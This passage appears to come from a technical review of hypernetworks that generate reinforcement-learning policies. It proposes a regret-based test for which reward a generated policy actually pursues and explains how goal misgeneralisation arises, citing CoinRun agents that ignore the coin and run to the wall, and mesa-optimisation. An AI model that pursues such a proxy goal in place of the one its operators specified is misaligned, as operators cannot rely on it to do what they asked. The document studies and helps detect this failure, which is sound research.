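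A hypernetwork that takes a speed as its input shares what it learns between tasks, but the policies it generates can still switch abruptly from one trained speed to the next, which is close to storing a separate policy for each. A sufficiently flexible hypernetwork can represent both this solution and one that changes steadily with ψ. Which one it learns depends on its starting weights, its architecture and the training algorithm. Greater expressiveness does not by itself make it more likely to learn the one that follows the specified reward.

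### What a better score implies about the goal

A high score is sometimes enough to show which goal a policy is pursuing. With the reward −|v − ψ|, where v is the cheetah's speed and ψ is the target speed, the average loss per step is the average speed error. If the cheetah loses only 0.1 per step at an unseen target of 5.5, and the nearest training speeds were 4 and 7, it can't be running at a training speed. Its behaviour closely matches what the reward specifies at that target, whatever design produced it.

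A better score alone is weaker evidence that generating weights helps. If the requested speed is 8, a conditioned policy might make the cheetah lurch between 6 and 10, with an average speed of 8 and an average error of 2. A generated policy might make it run smoothly at 7, with an error of 1. The generated policy has half the loss, but it looks like a competent policy for a target speed of 7, while the conditioned policy looks like a clumsy attempt at 8. Choosing the design with the higher return would therefore favor the policy that pursues the wrong speed.

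Success rates have a similar limitation. On ML10's new tasks, a success means that the arm did what the task required, which is fairly direct evidence that it pursued the right goal. But the hypernetwork failed in about three-quarters of its attempts, and Beck and colleagues don't separate failures where the arm attempted the right task badly from those where it competently did something else. A design could raise the success rate by reducing only the first kind of failure.

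## How to tell which reward a generated policy pursues

To tell a poor attempt at the requested task from a competent attempt at a different one, a researcher can also score the same runs under the other rewards in the family.

### One policy, every reward

Suppose H has generated a policy π for the parameter ψ. For any parameter ψ′ in the family, including ψ itself, let J_ψ′(π) be the expected return of π under the reward for ψ′. Raw returns under different rewards aren't comparable, so the test uses regret, which Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define as the shortfall in expected return compared with an optimal policy. Nobody knows the optimal policy for a running robot, so a policy π\*_ψ′ trained directly on ψ′ has to stand in for it. Dividing by the gap between that policy and a random one puts every reward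 on the same scale:

regret(ψ′) = [J_ψ′(π\*_ψ′) − J_ψ′(π)] / [J_ψ′(π\*_ψ′) − J_ψ′(π_random)]

Regret is 0 for a policy as good as the directly trained one and 1 for a policy no better than random. The score is 1 minus the regret, so higher is better. The best-fitting parameter is the ψ′ with the lowest regret, even if the operator requested a different one.

In this example with invented numbers, the operator has requested a speed of 12, and the reward has gentler penalties than −|v − ψ|.

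| Reward for speed | Score | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 12 (requested) | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The generated policy's best-fitting parameter is 8, because it runs at 8 almost as well as a policy trained for that speed. Anyone who saw only the last row would probably mistake the generated policy for a mediocre attempt at 12.

The test has three possible outcomes:

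- **Faithful:** the best-fitting parameter is the requested one, and the policy scores well under it.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** the best-fitting parameter is a different one, and the policy scores well under it.
- **Capability failure:** the policy doesn't score well under any parameter.

"Well" needs a cut-off, such as 0.9, that the researchers choose before they see the results. Shah and colleagues likewise require a near-optimal score on some non-trivial task. Speed 0 is trivial because a collapsed, motionless cheetah achieves it perfectly. A random policy is also nearly perfect at speed 0, which makes the score's denominator close to zero and the score meaningless, so the list of candidates should exclude that speed.

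The test distinguishes the two cheetahs from the end of the last section, whose policies were both generated for speed 8. If the reward is −|v − ψ| and a random policy stays near speed 0, the cheetah that runs smoothly at 7 scores 0.875 under the reward for 8 and 1 under the reward for 7, so it shows goal misgeneralisation. The cheetah that lurches between 6 and 10 scores at most 0.8 under the reward for any speed, so it shows capability failure.

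When the task parameter is a speed, the reward depends only on the robot's speed v and the candidate parameter ψ′, so one recording of v is enough to calculate the return under every candidate. Researchers can repeat the test for many requested values of ψ and plot the best-fitting parameter against the requested one. The points lie along the diagonal if the generator follows the request, or along a flat line if it ignores ψ.

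### Choosing the reference policies

The score of 0.60 at speed 12 counts against the generator only because a policy trained directly at 12 did much better. If the cheetah's legs couldn't move faster than 8, the directly trained policy would also run at 8, and the generated policy would score about 1 at both 8 and 12, which would be no evidence of a wrong goal. If the researchers had used the theoretical maximum return as their reference, the robot's physical limit would have looked like a fault in the generator. Abdel Sadek and colleagues faced a similar problem because some of their test mazes had no solution, so they took the return of agents trained entirely on that type of maze as the highest they could expect.

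The directly trained policy may also get stuck at 8 when the body could manage 12, which would make the generated policy look faithful when it isn't. Training several reference policies and keeping the best one reduces this risk. In one maze game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated the best possible return from the highest return any run had achieved. Good runs were rare, so the estimates were biased, and a training method that relied on them did worse than ordinary training on random mazes.

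A random policy is a rather weak reference at the other end of the scale, since a policy can beat it while ignoring the goal. For example, *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the video game with the moved coin, a trained agent still got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. For the cheetah, a stricter reference would be a policy trained on all the speeds at once without receiving ψ.

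### Two swapped policies

Hypervolume and sparsity can miss a complete mismatch between reward weights and policies. Take a generator that produces just two policies. The first earns returns of (10, 1) and the second (1, 10). A user with reward weights (0.9, 0.1) should get the first policy, which is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1

If the generator swaps the two policies, the same user gets

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9

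The user with weights (0.1, 0.9) loses just as much. But the set of policies is the same as before, so the hypervolume (measured from zero) is still 19 and the sparsity is unchanged.

Expected utility, another common score, may or may not detect the swap, because researchers use the name for two different formulas. *Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines it as

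E[max over π of ω·J(π)]

This formula takes the best policy in the set for each ω. It gives 9.1 for both users with or without the swap, since the right policy is always somewhere in the set. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) and *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead use

E[ω·J(π_ω)]

where π_ω is the policy that the user with weights ω really gets. The swap lowers this score from 9.1 to 1.9. The two formulas are easy to confuse. *One Policy, Many Styles* cites de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, as a precedent for its formula, although their definition takes the maximum.

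Hypervolume can also mislead because, as *GraphAllocBench* (2026) notes, an agent can reach a high value by getting close to the front only some of the time. A user who requests a single policy may then get a poor one. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) calls hypervolume inapplicable when users combine the objectives in a weighted sum, as they do in PSL-MORL, Hyper-MORL and MORLAX.

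A complete swap is unlikely for weights that these methods trained on, because the training objective penalises it. But if it happened for weights they didn't train on, the published hypervolumes wouldn't show it.

### Agents that ignore the weights

De las Heras Molins and colleagues showed that the problem occurs in practice. They compared a conditioned policy, trained with a version of PPO, with ordinary PPO agents that never received the weights. They tested both on versions of Tetris, Snake and a team battle game, each with three objectives. They also calculated the rank correlation between each objective's weight and its return, which is 1 if the return always rises with the weight, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if the return always falls as the weight rises.

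| Game | Hypervolume, ordinary PPO | Hypervolume, conditioned policy | Rank correlations, conditioned policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battle game | 1.33 | 0.37 | 0.52, 0.74, 0.06 |
| Snake | 1.17 | 1.02 | −0.16, −0.66, 0.96 |
| Tetris | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.87, 0.73, 0.70 |

In two of the three games, the agent that ignored the user's preferences had a higher hypervolume and a higher expected utility under the formula that takes the maximum. The correlations between weights and returns show where the conditioned policy responded to its weights. In Tetris it responded to all three weights, but in Snake a higher weight on one objective went with a lower return on it, which the researchers suspect was due to a badly designed reward.

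Rank correlation is a useful first check that needs no directly trained reference policies, but it measures only the order of the results. A generator that always produced a policy for a speed 2 below the request would have a perfect rank correlation between requested and achieved speeds. Finding the best-fitting parameter would reveal this constant error, but it requires training the reference policies. Rank correlation can also understate how faithful the policies are. With three objectives, the other two weights vary between requests, so the return on one objective may not rise every time its weight does, even with perfect policies.

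### When several rewards fit

Behaviour can't always identify a single reward. Potential-based shaping, for example, changes a reward without changing which policies are optimal. It takes any function Φ that assigns a number to each state and adds a term to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If Φ is the cheetah's speed, the extra term pays the cheetah for speeding up and charges it for slowing down, which looks like a different goal. But when the discounted extra terms are added up over an endless run, everything cancels except the start:

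[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The cheetah can't influence its starting state, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount. The shift cancels out of the regret formula, so R₁ and R₂ always give the same score. Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change the score either.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much can be inferred about a reward from an optimal policy. Even with unlimited data, an observer learns only which actions are best in each state, not how much worse the others are. If the observer sees only recorded runs, the reward is even less certain in states that the policy never visits.

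The speed family mostly avoids this problem because each target speed calls for different behaviour. The problem remains with reward weights because different weights can call for the same behaviour. Among the running, jogging and motionless cheetahs used earlier, running is the best choice whenever speed has more than about 43% of the weight. Running is therefore the best choice for speed weights of both 0.5 and 0.9, so the test returns a range of best-fitting weights. The policy is faithful if the requested weights fall anywhere in that range.

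Ties like this are harmless while the environment stays the same, because the same behaviour is optimal under all the tied rewards, but a new environment can break them. Suppose that during training an action always leads to state A and never to state B. Two rewards can then assign completely different values to B without affecting the best policy. If the environment changes so that the action leads to B, the best policy may take the action under one reward and avoid it under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove a strong version of this for rewards that depend on the next state. Two such rewards can have equal expected values for every action in the first environment and still differ by any amount wherever the second environment has different transitions.

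Langosco and colleagues call this experimental unidentifiability and connect it with goal misgeneralisation, because an agent may never have trained in situations where its goal and the intended one lead to different behaviour. In practice, the remedy is to run the test in several environments. For example, a tailwind would distinguish the two cheetahs described earlier, whose rewards led to the same recordings on level ground.

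### Goals outside the family

The test can identify only the goals on its list. If a generated cheetah policy has learned to save energy and does it well, it may still score badly under every target speed, and the result will count as a capability failure. Researchers can add rewards for other goals, such as low energy use or maximum speed, but only if they think of them first. Langosco and colleagues did this with their coin-collecting agent, which might have been heading for the end wall or just moving right. They made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there.

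A policy can also pursue different goals at different times. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied a network trained in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In new mazes, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Averaging over episodes can hide this. A cheetah that runs at 4 in half its episodes and at 12 in the other half has an average error of 4 for every target between 4 and 12, so it would be counted as a capability failure. Scoring each episode separately would reveal two competent behaviours.

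### Behaviour or internal search

The best-fitting parameter describes how a policy behaves. Langosco and colleagues use the term "behavioural objective" for the reward that an agent appears to optimise in new conditions. In this sense, a policy pursues speed 8 if it reliably acts as a good policy for speed 8 would.

A stricter definition of pursuing a reward depends on what happens inside the network. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that do well on an objective explicitly represented within it. It calls a trained network of this kind a mesa-optimiser. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so, though the person who designed it did search.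 Ngo and colleagues use a somewhat looser definition, in which a policy plans towards a goal if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to certain outcomes. They leave open how far policies trained without an explicit model of the world do this.

HyperZero's generated policies are unlikely to search internally. They have a single hidden layer and no memory, so they can't build up a plan from one step to the next. Hubinger and colleagues list memory, large capacity and varied tasks that each need a new solution among the conditions that favour mesa-optimisers. They expect training to produce mostly well-tuned rules of thumb when it takes far more computation than running the network. That seems to describe a small generated policy, though this is an inference, because their paper is about learned systems in general.

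A policy that reacts without planning can still have the wrong behavioural objective. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralisation can occur without mesa-optimisation, which their experiments don't demonstrate. If an operator requests a speed of 12 and the cheetah holds 8, the current run misses the target whether the cheetah is planning or only reacting.

Whether a policy searches for ways to meet an objective or only reacts affects what the operator can predict about new conditions. A network that searched for ways to run at a speed of 8 would probably try to hold 8 on a hill too. Reflexes tuned on level ground might give 8 on the flat and 5 uphill. A best-fitting parameter measured in one environment is therefore weaker evidence about other environments if the policy is small and reactive, which is another reason to repeat the test.

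The hypernetwork is larger than the policies it generates, and it is less clear that the hypernetwork does no search than that the policies do none. HyPoGen's blocks behave like training steps, but they have no real error to measure, so they reproduce the results of a search more than they carry one out. They also finish before the robot starts to move.

Evolution selects DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that such an "information funnel" favours compact solutions such as general search procedures. Training a hypernetwork also shapes the policy only indirectly, but HyperZero has hundreds of times as many weights as each policy it generates, so there is little pressure to compress any one policy.

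### Existing tests

Langosco and colleagues ran a small version of the full test, though without a hypernetwork. In a simulated grid, they defined one reward for each reachable square. To apply their definition of goal misgeneralisation, they calculated whether each recorded path was more likely to come from an agent trying to reach one of the squares or from an arbitrary policy. When a policy went to the place where the goal used to be, the method gave a 99.99% probability that it was goal-directed. When a policy got stuck after its starting point moved, the probability was about 7%. The calculation can also estimate which square the agent was trying to reach, which corresponds to the best-fitting parameter. They warn that the method quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

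Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two rewards, one for reaching a piece of cheese and one for reaching the corner where it usually lay. When the cheese was not in the corner, agents that had rarely seen it anywhere else earned a high return under the corner reward, which is good evidence that they hadn't just become incompetent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) instead measures how much better than chance a given objective predicts a policy's actions. This could help when a policy scores well under some reward by accident.

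A non-exhaustive search found no study that had run such a test on policies from a hypernetwork. *Hyper-Universal Policy Approximation* comes fairly close. It counts the positions from which a policy reaches the requested goal, but not how often the other positions lead to a different goal, such as one from training. That second count would distinguish policies that reach the wrong goal from policies that go round in circles.

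HyperZero would be an easy place to start. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues already trained separate agents for the training and held-out speeds, and these agents could serve as the reference policies. The remaining work is to record the speeds that the generated policies hold and score each recording under all 40 rewards.

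## How a generator can produce a policy for the wrong reward

H can output a policy for the wrong reward even if the rewards and the training data contain no mistakes, because generators that fit every training task can still produce different policies for other requests. A toy problem that can be worked out by hand shows four ways this can happen. Nobody appears to have looked for the parameter that best fits a hypernetwork's policies, so the evidence beyond the toy problem comes from theorems and from experiments on other networks.

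In the toy problem, an agent starts at position 0 on a line, with one target at +1 and another at −1. The episode ends when the agent reaches either target. H outputs a single number θ, which is the whole policy. The agent walks right if θ is positive, walks left if θ is negative, and stays still if θ is zero.

### Switching in the wrong place

Suppose the target at +1 pays w and the one at −1 pays 1 − w. The agent should go right if w is above 0.5 and left if it is below. Training covers w = 0.1, where the expert's action is −1, and w = 0.6, where it is +1. A linear generator that fits both experts is

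θ = 4w − 1.4

This line crosses zero at w = 0.35 instead of 0.5. If a user requests w = 0.45, θ is 0.4 and the agent walks straight to the right-hand target, which gives a reward of 0.45, although the other target gives 0.55. This behaviour would be optimal for any w above 0.5, so the error is a case of goal misgeneralisation, and it occurs well inside the trained range.

The average return would hardly reveal the problem. If requests are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.6, the agent goes to the wrong target for 30% of them but still gets 93% of the best possible return. Mistakes near the true switching point reduce the return only slightly because the two targets give almost the same reward there. Even so, at w = 0.45 the generated policy does worse than picking a target at random, which would get 0.5 on average.

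Training H on rewards instead of expert actions would leave the same gap. Any generator whose output is negative at 0.1 and positive at 0.6 earns the maximum reward in training, no matter where between them the output changes sign. Training on more closely spaced weights helps. If the experts covered all weights from 0.1 to 0.6 evenly, the output of the same linear generator, fitted by least squares, would change sign at about 0.506.

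Switching points are normal when the specified reward is a weighted sum. As *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains, a fixed policy has a fixed vector of returns J, so its weighted return ω·J is a linear function of the reward weights ω. With two objectives, each policy is a straight line on a graph of return against weight. The optimal value is the height of the highest line:

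V\*(ω) = max over π of ω·J(π)

The upper edge of a set of straight lines is piecewise linear and convex, meaning it consists of straight segments whose slopes increase from left to right. In the toy problem, the two lines are w and 1 − w, and their upper edge is a V with its lowest point at w = 0.5. The same policy stays optimal along each segment, and the optimal policy changes abruptly at each corner.

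*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the convexity in another way, by looking ahead one step at a time. Take two sets of weights and a mixture of them. An agent that has to choose one action for the mixed reward can do no better than the same mixture of two agents' values, where each agent chooses the best action for its own weights. If this holds for one step of looking ahead, it holds for two, and so on without limit, which gives

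V\*(λω¹ + (1 − λ)ω²) ≤ λV\*(ω¹) + (1 − λ)V\*(ω²)

for any λ between 0 and 1.

The number of segments can be small. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) describes the convex coverage set, a finite set that includes an optimal policy for every choice of linear weights. For the cheetah that can run, jog or lie still, this set has three policies, and the best one changes when speed's share of the weight reaches 20% and again at about 43%. A robot with continuous actions can have a curved front, where the best policy changes gradually with the weights, but it still jumps wherever the front is flat or bends inwards.

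Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, studies the same question for rewards in general. Optimal action values respond smoothly to the reward. If two reward functions never differ by more than δ, their optimal values differ by at most

δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. The optimal policy has no such guarantee. Xu proves that it changes continuously as long as each state has a single best action, for the given reward and for all rewards close to it, but can jump where two actions tie. To prove the second part, Xu raises the value of one tied action by a small amount ε and works backwards through the Bellman equation to find a reward that produces these values. The new reward differs from the old one by at most ε(1 + γ), yet the raised action is now the only best one, however small ε is. The paper is mainly about language models, but these theorems cover MDPs generally. In the toy problem,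 moving w from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the value of each target by only 0.02 and reverses the agent's direction.

A hypernetwork built from standard layers is a continuous function, so it can't jump from one policy to another without passing through intermediate weights. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* points out that for robots whose motors may run in reverse, an average of two incompatible control rules can be incoherent. If the hypernetwork switches policies in the wrong place, there may therefore be a narrow band of capability failure around the switch, and on one side of that band the policies may competently pursue the wrong goal.

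Changing the reward can remove the jumps. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, replace the weighted sum with a smooth Tchebycheff utility, which depends mostly on the objective with the largest weighted shortfall from its best possible value. They prove that every set of positive weights then has exactly one best vector of returns. This vector changes continuously with the weights, at a bounded rate if every weight stays above some minimum. In the toy problem, an agent that goes right with probability p has weighted shortfalls of w(1 − p) and (1 − w)p. Without the smoothing, p = w minimizes the larger shortfall, so the best policy changes steadily with w. But a user who wanted the weighted sum would get less reward. At w = 0.45, this policy earns 0.505 on average, while always going left earns 0.55.

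Kubo and colleagues prove these results for finite problems solved exactly. Their deep-learning version is a conditioned policy. They note that earlier single-network methods mostly assumed, without checking, that policies vary smoothly with preferences. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu, 2024) reports that in practice the optimal policy tends to change continuously with the task, apart from a few isolated jumps.

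Trained hypernetworks do jump between policies. On the cheetah, Hyper-MORL produced clearly different policies for two similar sets of reward weights. Shu and colleagues didn't test whether the jump came at the right weights, so it is still only an inference that hypernetworks switch policies at the wrong ones. This error is most likely with many objectives, where the weights sampled in training lie far apart. Task families defined by a target speed mostly avoid it, because the best speed changes steadily with ψ.

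### Descriptors that vary together

For the next example, one target pays 1 and the other pays nothing. The task parameter has two entries. The entry d₁ gives the paying side, 1 for right and −1 for left, and d₂ is an irrelevant label, such as a code for the room. In training the two are always equal, so H receives only (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The generator is

θ = u₁d₁ + u₂d₂

and it should ideally learn u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0. But any two weights that sum to 1 fit the training tasks perfectly, including u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 1, which ignores the paying side altogether.

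The training algorithm determines which of these solutions H reaches. If the loss is (θ − d₁)², its gradient is 2(θ − d₁)d₁ with respect to u₁ and 2(θ − d₁)d₂ with respect to u₂. These are equal whenever d₁ = d₂, so gradient descent from zero changes both weights equally and stops when each is one half.

| Task parameter | θ | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 1 | Right, correct |
| (1, −1) | 0 | Stays still |
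| (1, −3) | −1 | Left, wrong target |

All three requests are for the right-hand target and differ only in the irrelevant label, but the same generator produces a success, a capability failure and a case of goal misgeneralisation. For (1, −3), it outputs exactly the policy it learned for the left-hand target.

A label of −3 lies outside the trained range, but the same failure can occur within it. Suppose the label had been 3 or −3 in training, always with the same sign as d₁. Larger inputs produce larger updates, so gradient descent from zero would give u₁ = 0.1 and u₂ = 0.3. The input (1, −3) now gives −0.8 and sends the agent to the wrong target, although H has trained on both numbers, but never together. The units used to record the label can therefore determine which goal the agent pursues.

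Langosco and colleagues found a similar effect with colour and shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Training had given it no reason to prefer colour to shape, so the preference must have come from the network or the learning algorithm. The agent used an ordinary network, not a hypernetwork, and it saw the colour and shape in the maze instead of receiving them through a task parameter.

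HyperZero's joint experiments varied speed and torso length largely independently, which helps prevent the hypernetwork from responding to one when it should respond to the other. Correlated features are harder to avoid in goal images. If every demonstration that ends with a closed drawer also has a lamp switched on, an image encoder passes information about both to the hypernetwork, and the lamp may influence the policy's weights more than the drawer does.

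The closest experiment with generated weights is in *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies*, which mainly used CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright. The task parameter contained five physical quantities, of which only the pole length changed, and up to 100 dummy numbers that were always 1 in training and 0 in the tests. A single dummy made little difference. With more, the conditioned policy got much worse, as did a design that multiplies state features by task features. The Decision Adapter, whose weights come from a hypernetwork, stayed fairly stable, and with 100 dummies it did much better than the conditioned policy with 20. The results were similar for a four-legged ant whose mass varied.

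These dummies were constant, so they didn't vary with any useful descriptor, but they can do harm in much the same way. An input that is always 1 during training acts as an extra bias. If a linear unit needs a constant of 1 and has 20 dummies and a bias to supply it, gradient descent from zero sets the bias and each dummy's weight to 1/21. Setting the dummies to zero then removes about 95% of the constant.

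The adapter's stability is encouraging, but it may not carry over to tasks where the reward varies. An agent can balance poles of different lengths well without knowing the length, and the adapter only adds a correction to an ordinary policy that never receives the task parameter, so a faulty correction may do little damage. A hypernetwork that generates the whole policy works without that ordinary policy, and an agent can't pursue the specified reward without using the parameter that specifies it. The adapter also generally did worse when its task parameter was wrong or noisy. Since the reward never changed in these experiments, they show how well each design performed when given irrelevant inputs, but not whether any of them pursued the wrong goal.

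### Regularities that every task shares

Sometimes the misleading feature isn't in the task parameter because it is the same in every training task. In an early demonstration of this, Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and gives a reward of 10, which is the only reward in the game. They trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin beside the wall at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random reachable places, the agents still got through the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

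To separate the two kinds of failure, they counted it as a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralisation when it reached the end but missed the coin. They also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and higher percentages reduced it further.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it now and then, so the researchers estimated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. Even the agents that had trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than this, which could mean that the coin attracted them slightly. Armstrong and colleagues found a similar small difference with another baseline, and thought it plausible that the trained agent was simply better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one of their levels, the agent jumped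 endlessly against the end wall with the coin in view behind it.

The value estimates were misleading too. Langosco and colleagues compared the output of the agent's value network on 950 images, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They were highest beside the end wall, although the agent ran through that wall when it could, so the policy and its value network had learned different substitutes for the coin. HyperZero and MORLAX generate a value network alongside each policy, so the two could also learn different substitutes for the intended reward, and the generated values may be a poor guide to the goal the policy has learned.

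Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and a substitute goal must correlate with the reward in training but not afterwards. They expect agents to learn substitutes that are easier to detect than the real goal or that provide more frequent feedback.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when that goal matches the reward only imperfectly in training. In another game, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, with two chests for every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Agents trained in a maze with the cheese somewhere near the top-right corner still used the corner as their goal, unless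 the area that could contain the cheese was quite large. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) reproduced the maze result with new agents in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*.

To see how a hypernetwork could spread such a mistake, suppose every task is to fetch a coin at speed ψ. H generates a policy that runs at speed ψ towards the point

p·c + q·e

where c is the position of the coin and e is the position of the end wall. If c = e in every training task, any p and q that sum to 1 will work at every speed. Suppose H settles on p = 0 and q = 1. If someone then puts the coin at 2 and the wall at 4, the agent runs to 4, at exactly the requested speed.

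Every generated policy has this fault. The right values of p and q don't depend on ψ, so H can store them in the part of its output that is the same for all tasks. Hyper-MORL and MORLAX have an explicit place for such values in the vector b, and PSL-MORL has one in its shared weights θ₁. A mistake stored there also affects policies for parameters that H never trained on.

Distillation doesn't avoid the problem, because experts heading for the coin and experts heading for the wall would leave the same recordings.

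Testing more values of ψ wouldn't expose the mistake either. The requested and achieved speeds would match, and no value of ψ represents "run to the wall", so a search for the best-fitting parameter would reveal nothing wrong until someone moved the coin. The same could happen with a cheetah trained only on firm, level ground. Its generated policies might hold a stride rate that gives the requested speed on that surface but a lower speed on ice.

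The CoinRun and maze experiments used ordinary networks with no task parameter, so applying their results to hypernetworks is an inference. The inference is fairly safe because the problem comes from the training tasks, and H has no other source of information about the goal.

### Requests beyond the trained range

Now suppose that θ is the speed at which a robot runs, and that training covers only ψ = 4 and ψ = −4. The generator θ = ψ fits both tasks. So does

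θ = 4 tanh(ψ)

to within 0.003, where tanh is a standard S-shaped function whose output stays between −1 and 1. If an operator requests a speed of 12, the first generator gives 12 and the second gives 4. The robot then carries out the nearest trained task, and it does the same for any request above 4. Levelling off can also distort requests inside the trained range if the training speeds are far apart. In this case a request for 2 gives 3.86.

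Whether a network levels off depends largely on its units. ReLU networks continue in a straight line once the input has passed their last bend, whereas tanh units flatten out. The softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into positive ones that sum to 1, also flattens out. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* uses softmax to keep training stable. It converts what the agent has inferred about the physics into two groups of four numbers, each group summing to 1, and the hypernetwork generates the adapter weights from these. The hypernetwork's input and the adapter weights therefore stay within fixed limits, however unusual the robot is. That method varies only the physics. If a desired speed went through the same step, the weights couldn't keep changing at the same rate as the requested speed rose, and they would often settle near those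 of some fixed policy.

A request outside the trained range can also produce an incompetent policy, and the warning from Faccio and colleagues about very high return commands applies here too. The Decision Adapter still performed well when a scaling error made its inputs two or three times too large, but it did worse when they were too large by orders of magnitude. That result doesn't show how the agents behaved when they did worse, so it doesn't establish that a hypernetwork's policies level off at the nearest trained task. The levelling off is only inferred from how the units behave, and a robot at its physical limit would produce the same plateau.

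### What generating weights changes

None of these four causes depends on generating weights. In the toy problem, a conditioned policy that receives w as an input could also output θ = 4w − 1.4. Both designs learn from the same tasks, which don't contain the missing information, though the mistake can show up differently in each.

For example, a conditioned policy that adds up its inputs might combine w with the agent's position x:

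a = 4w − 1.4 − 0.5x

At w = 0.1 this is negative everywhere between the targets, and at w = 0.6 it is positive everywhere, so the agent reaches the correct target in both training tasks. At w = 0.45 the agent walks right until x = 0.8 and stops there because a is now zero. It never reaches a target, which is a capability failure. The generated policy can't stall like this because H fixes the direction before the episode begins. It always reaches a target, but at w = 0.45 it reaches the wrong one. A generated policy that also responded to x could stall too, so this difference holds only for very simple generated policies.

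As requests move far outside the trained range, however, a generated policy may break down sooner than a conditioned one, unless something in the hypernetwork levels off first. In a conditioned ReLU policy, the action eventually changes linearly as ψ grows. In a hypernetwork with ReLU units, the generated weights also eventually change linearly, but the policy multiplies the weights of one layer by those of the next. If doubling ψ doubles the weights in both layers of a two-layer policy without biases, the policy's output becomes four times as large.

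One hazard arises only when weights are generated. H can learn different orderings of the same hidden units for two neighbouring tasks, and the weights halfway between the two sets may produce no useful behaviour. But a robot with such a policy would probably fall over or stand still. This is a capability failure, and it is much easier to notice than a robot running smoothly towards the wrong target.

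## What tests on unseen parameters have found

Most of the held-out parameters in HyperZero's and DCoPilot's tests lay between trained ones, and tests of the hypernetwork version of PEARL went only slightly beyond the speeds used in training. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* is stricter, testing separately inside and outside the trained range, but it varies only the physics. The best evidence about changed rewards comes from experiments that test agents on new combinations of preferences they saw in training.

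### Physics inside and outside the trained range

The method in that paper, DMA\*-SH, is meant for robots whose controls may work differently from one episode to the next. A motor might be wired backwards, for example, so that every command pushes the wrong way. Nobody tells the agent which wiring it has, so it has to infer this from its recent experience. At each step:

1. An encoder reads a sample of recent steps (about 25 of the last 128 in most tasks). Each contains a state, an action and the change in state that followed. The encoder condenses them into eight numbers, z.
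2. The hypernetwork turns z into ω, the weights of a small module called an adapter.
3. A dynamics model that contains this adapter predicts how the state will change.
4. The policy and the value function each contain an adapter with the same weights ω. They learn their remaining weights by ordinary reinforcement learning.

If x is the list of features that the policy has computed from the state, the adapter changes it to

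x + g(x; ω)

before the last layer picks an action. The hypernetwork therefore generates only part of the policy, and the rest is the same in every context.

The encoder and the hypernetwork train only on the prediction error,

L = ‖δŝ − δs‖²

where δs is the real change in state and δŝ the predicted one. The training algorithm stops the policy's gradient before it reaches ω, so reward never changes the hypernetwork. This may seem an odd restriction, since the policy is what the user wants. But when the researchers removed the block for the policy, returns fell almost to zero in the tasks they tried with incompatible controls. Removing it for the value function also lowered performance. They argue that prediction gives a useful signal from the first step, while an agent that has misjudged its own controls gets rewards that are sparse or misleading.

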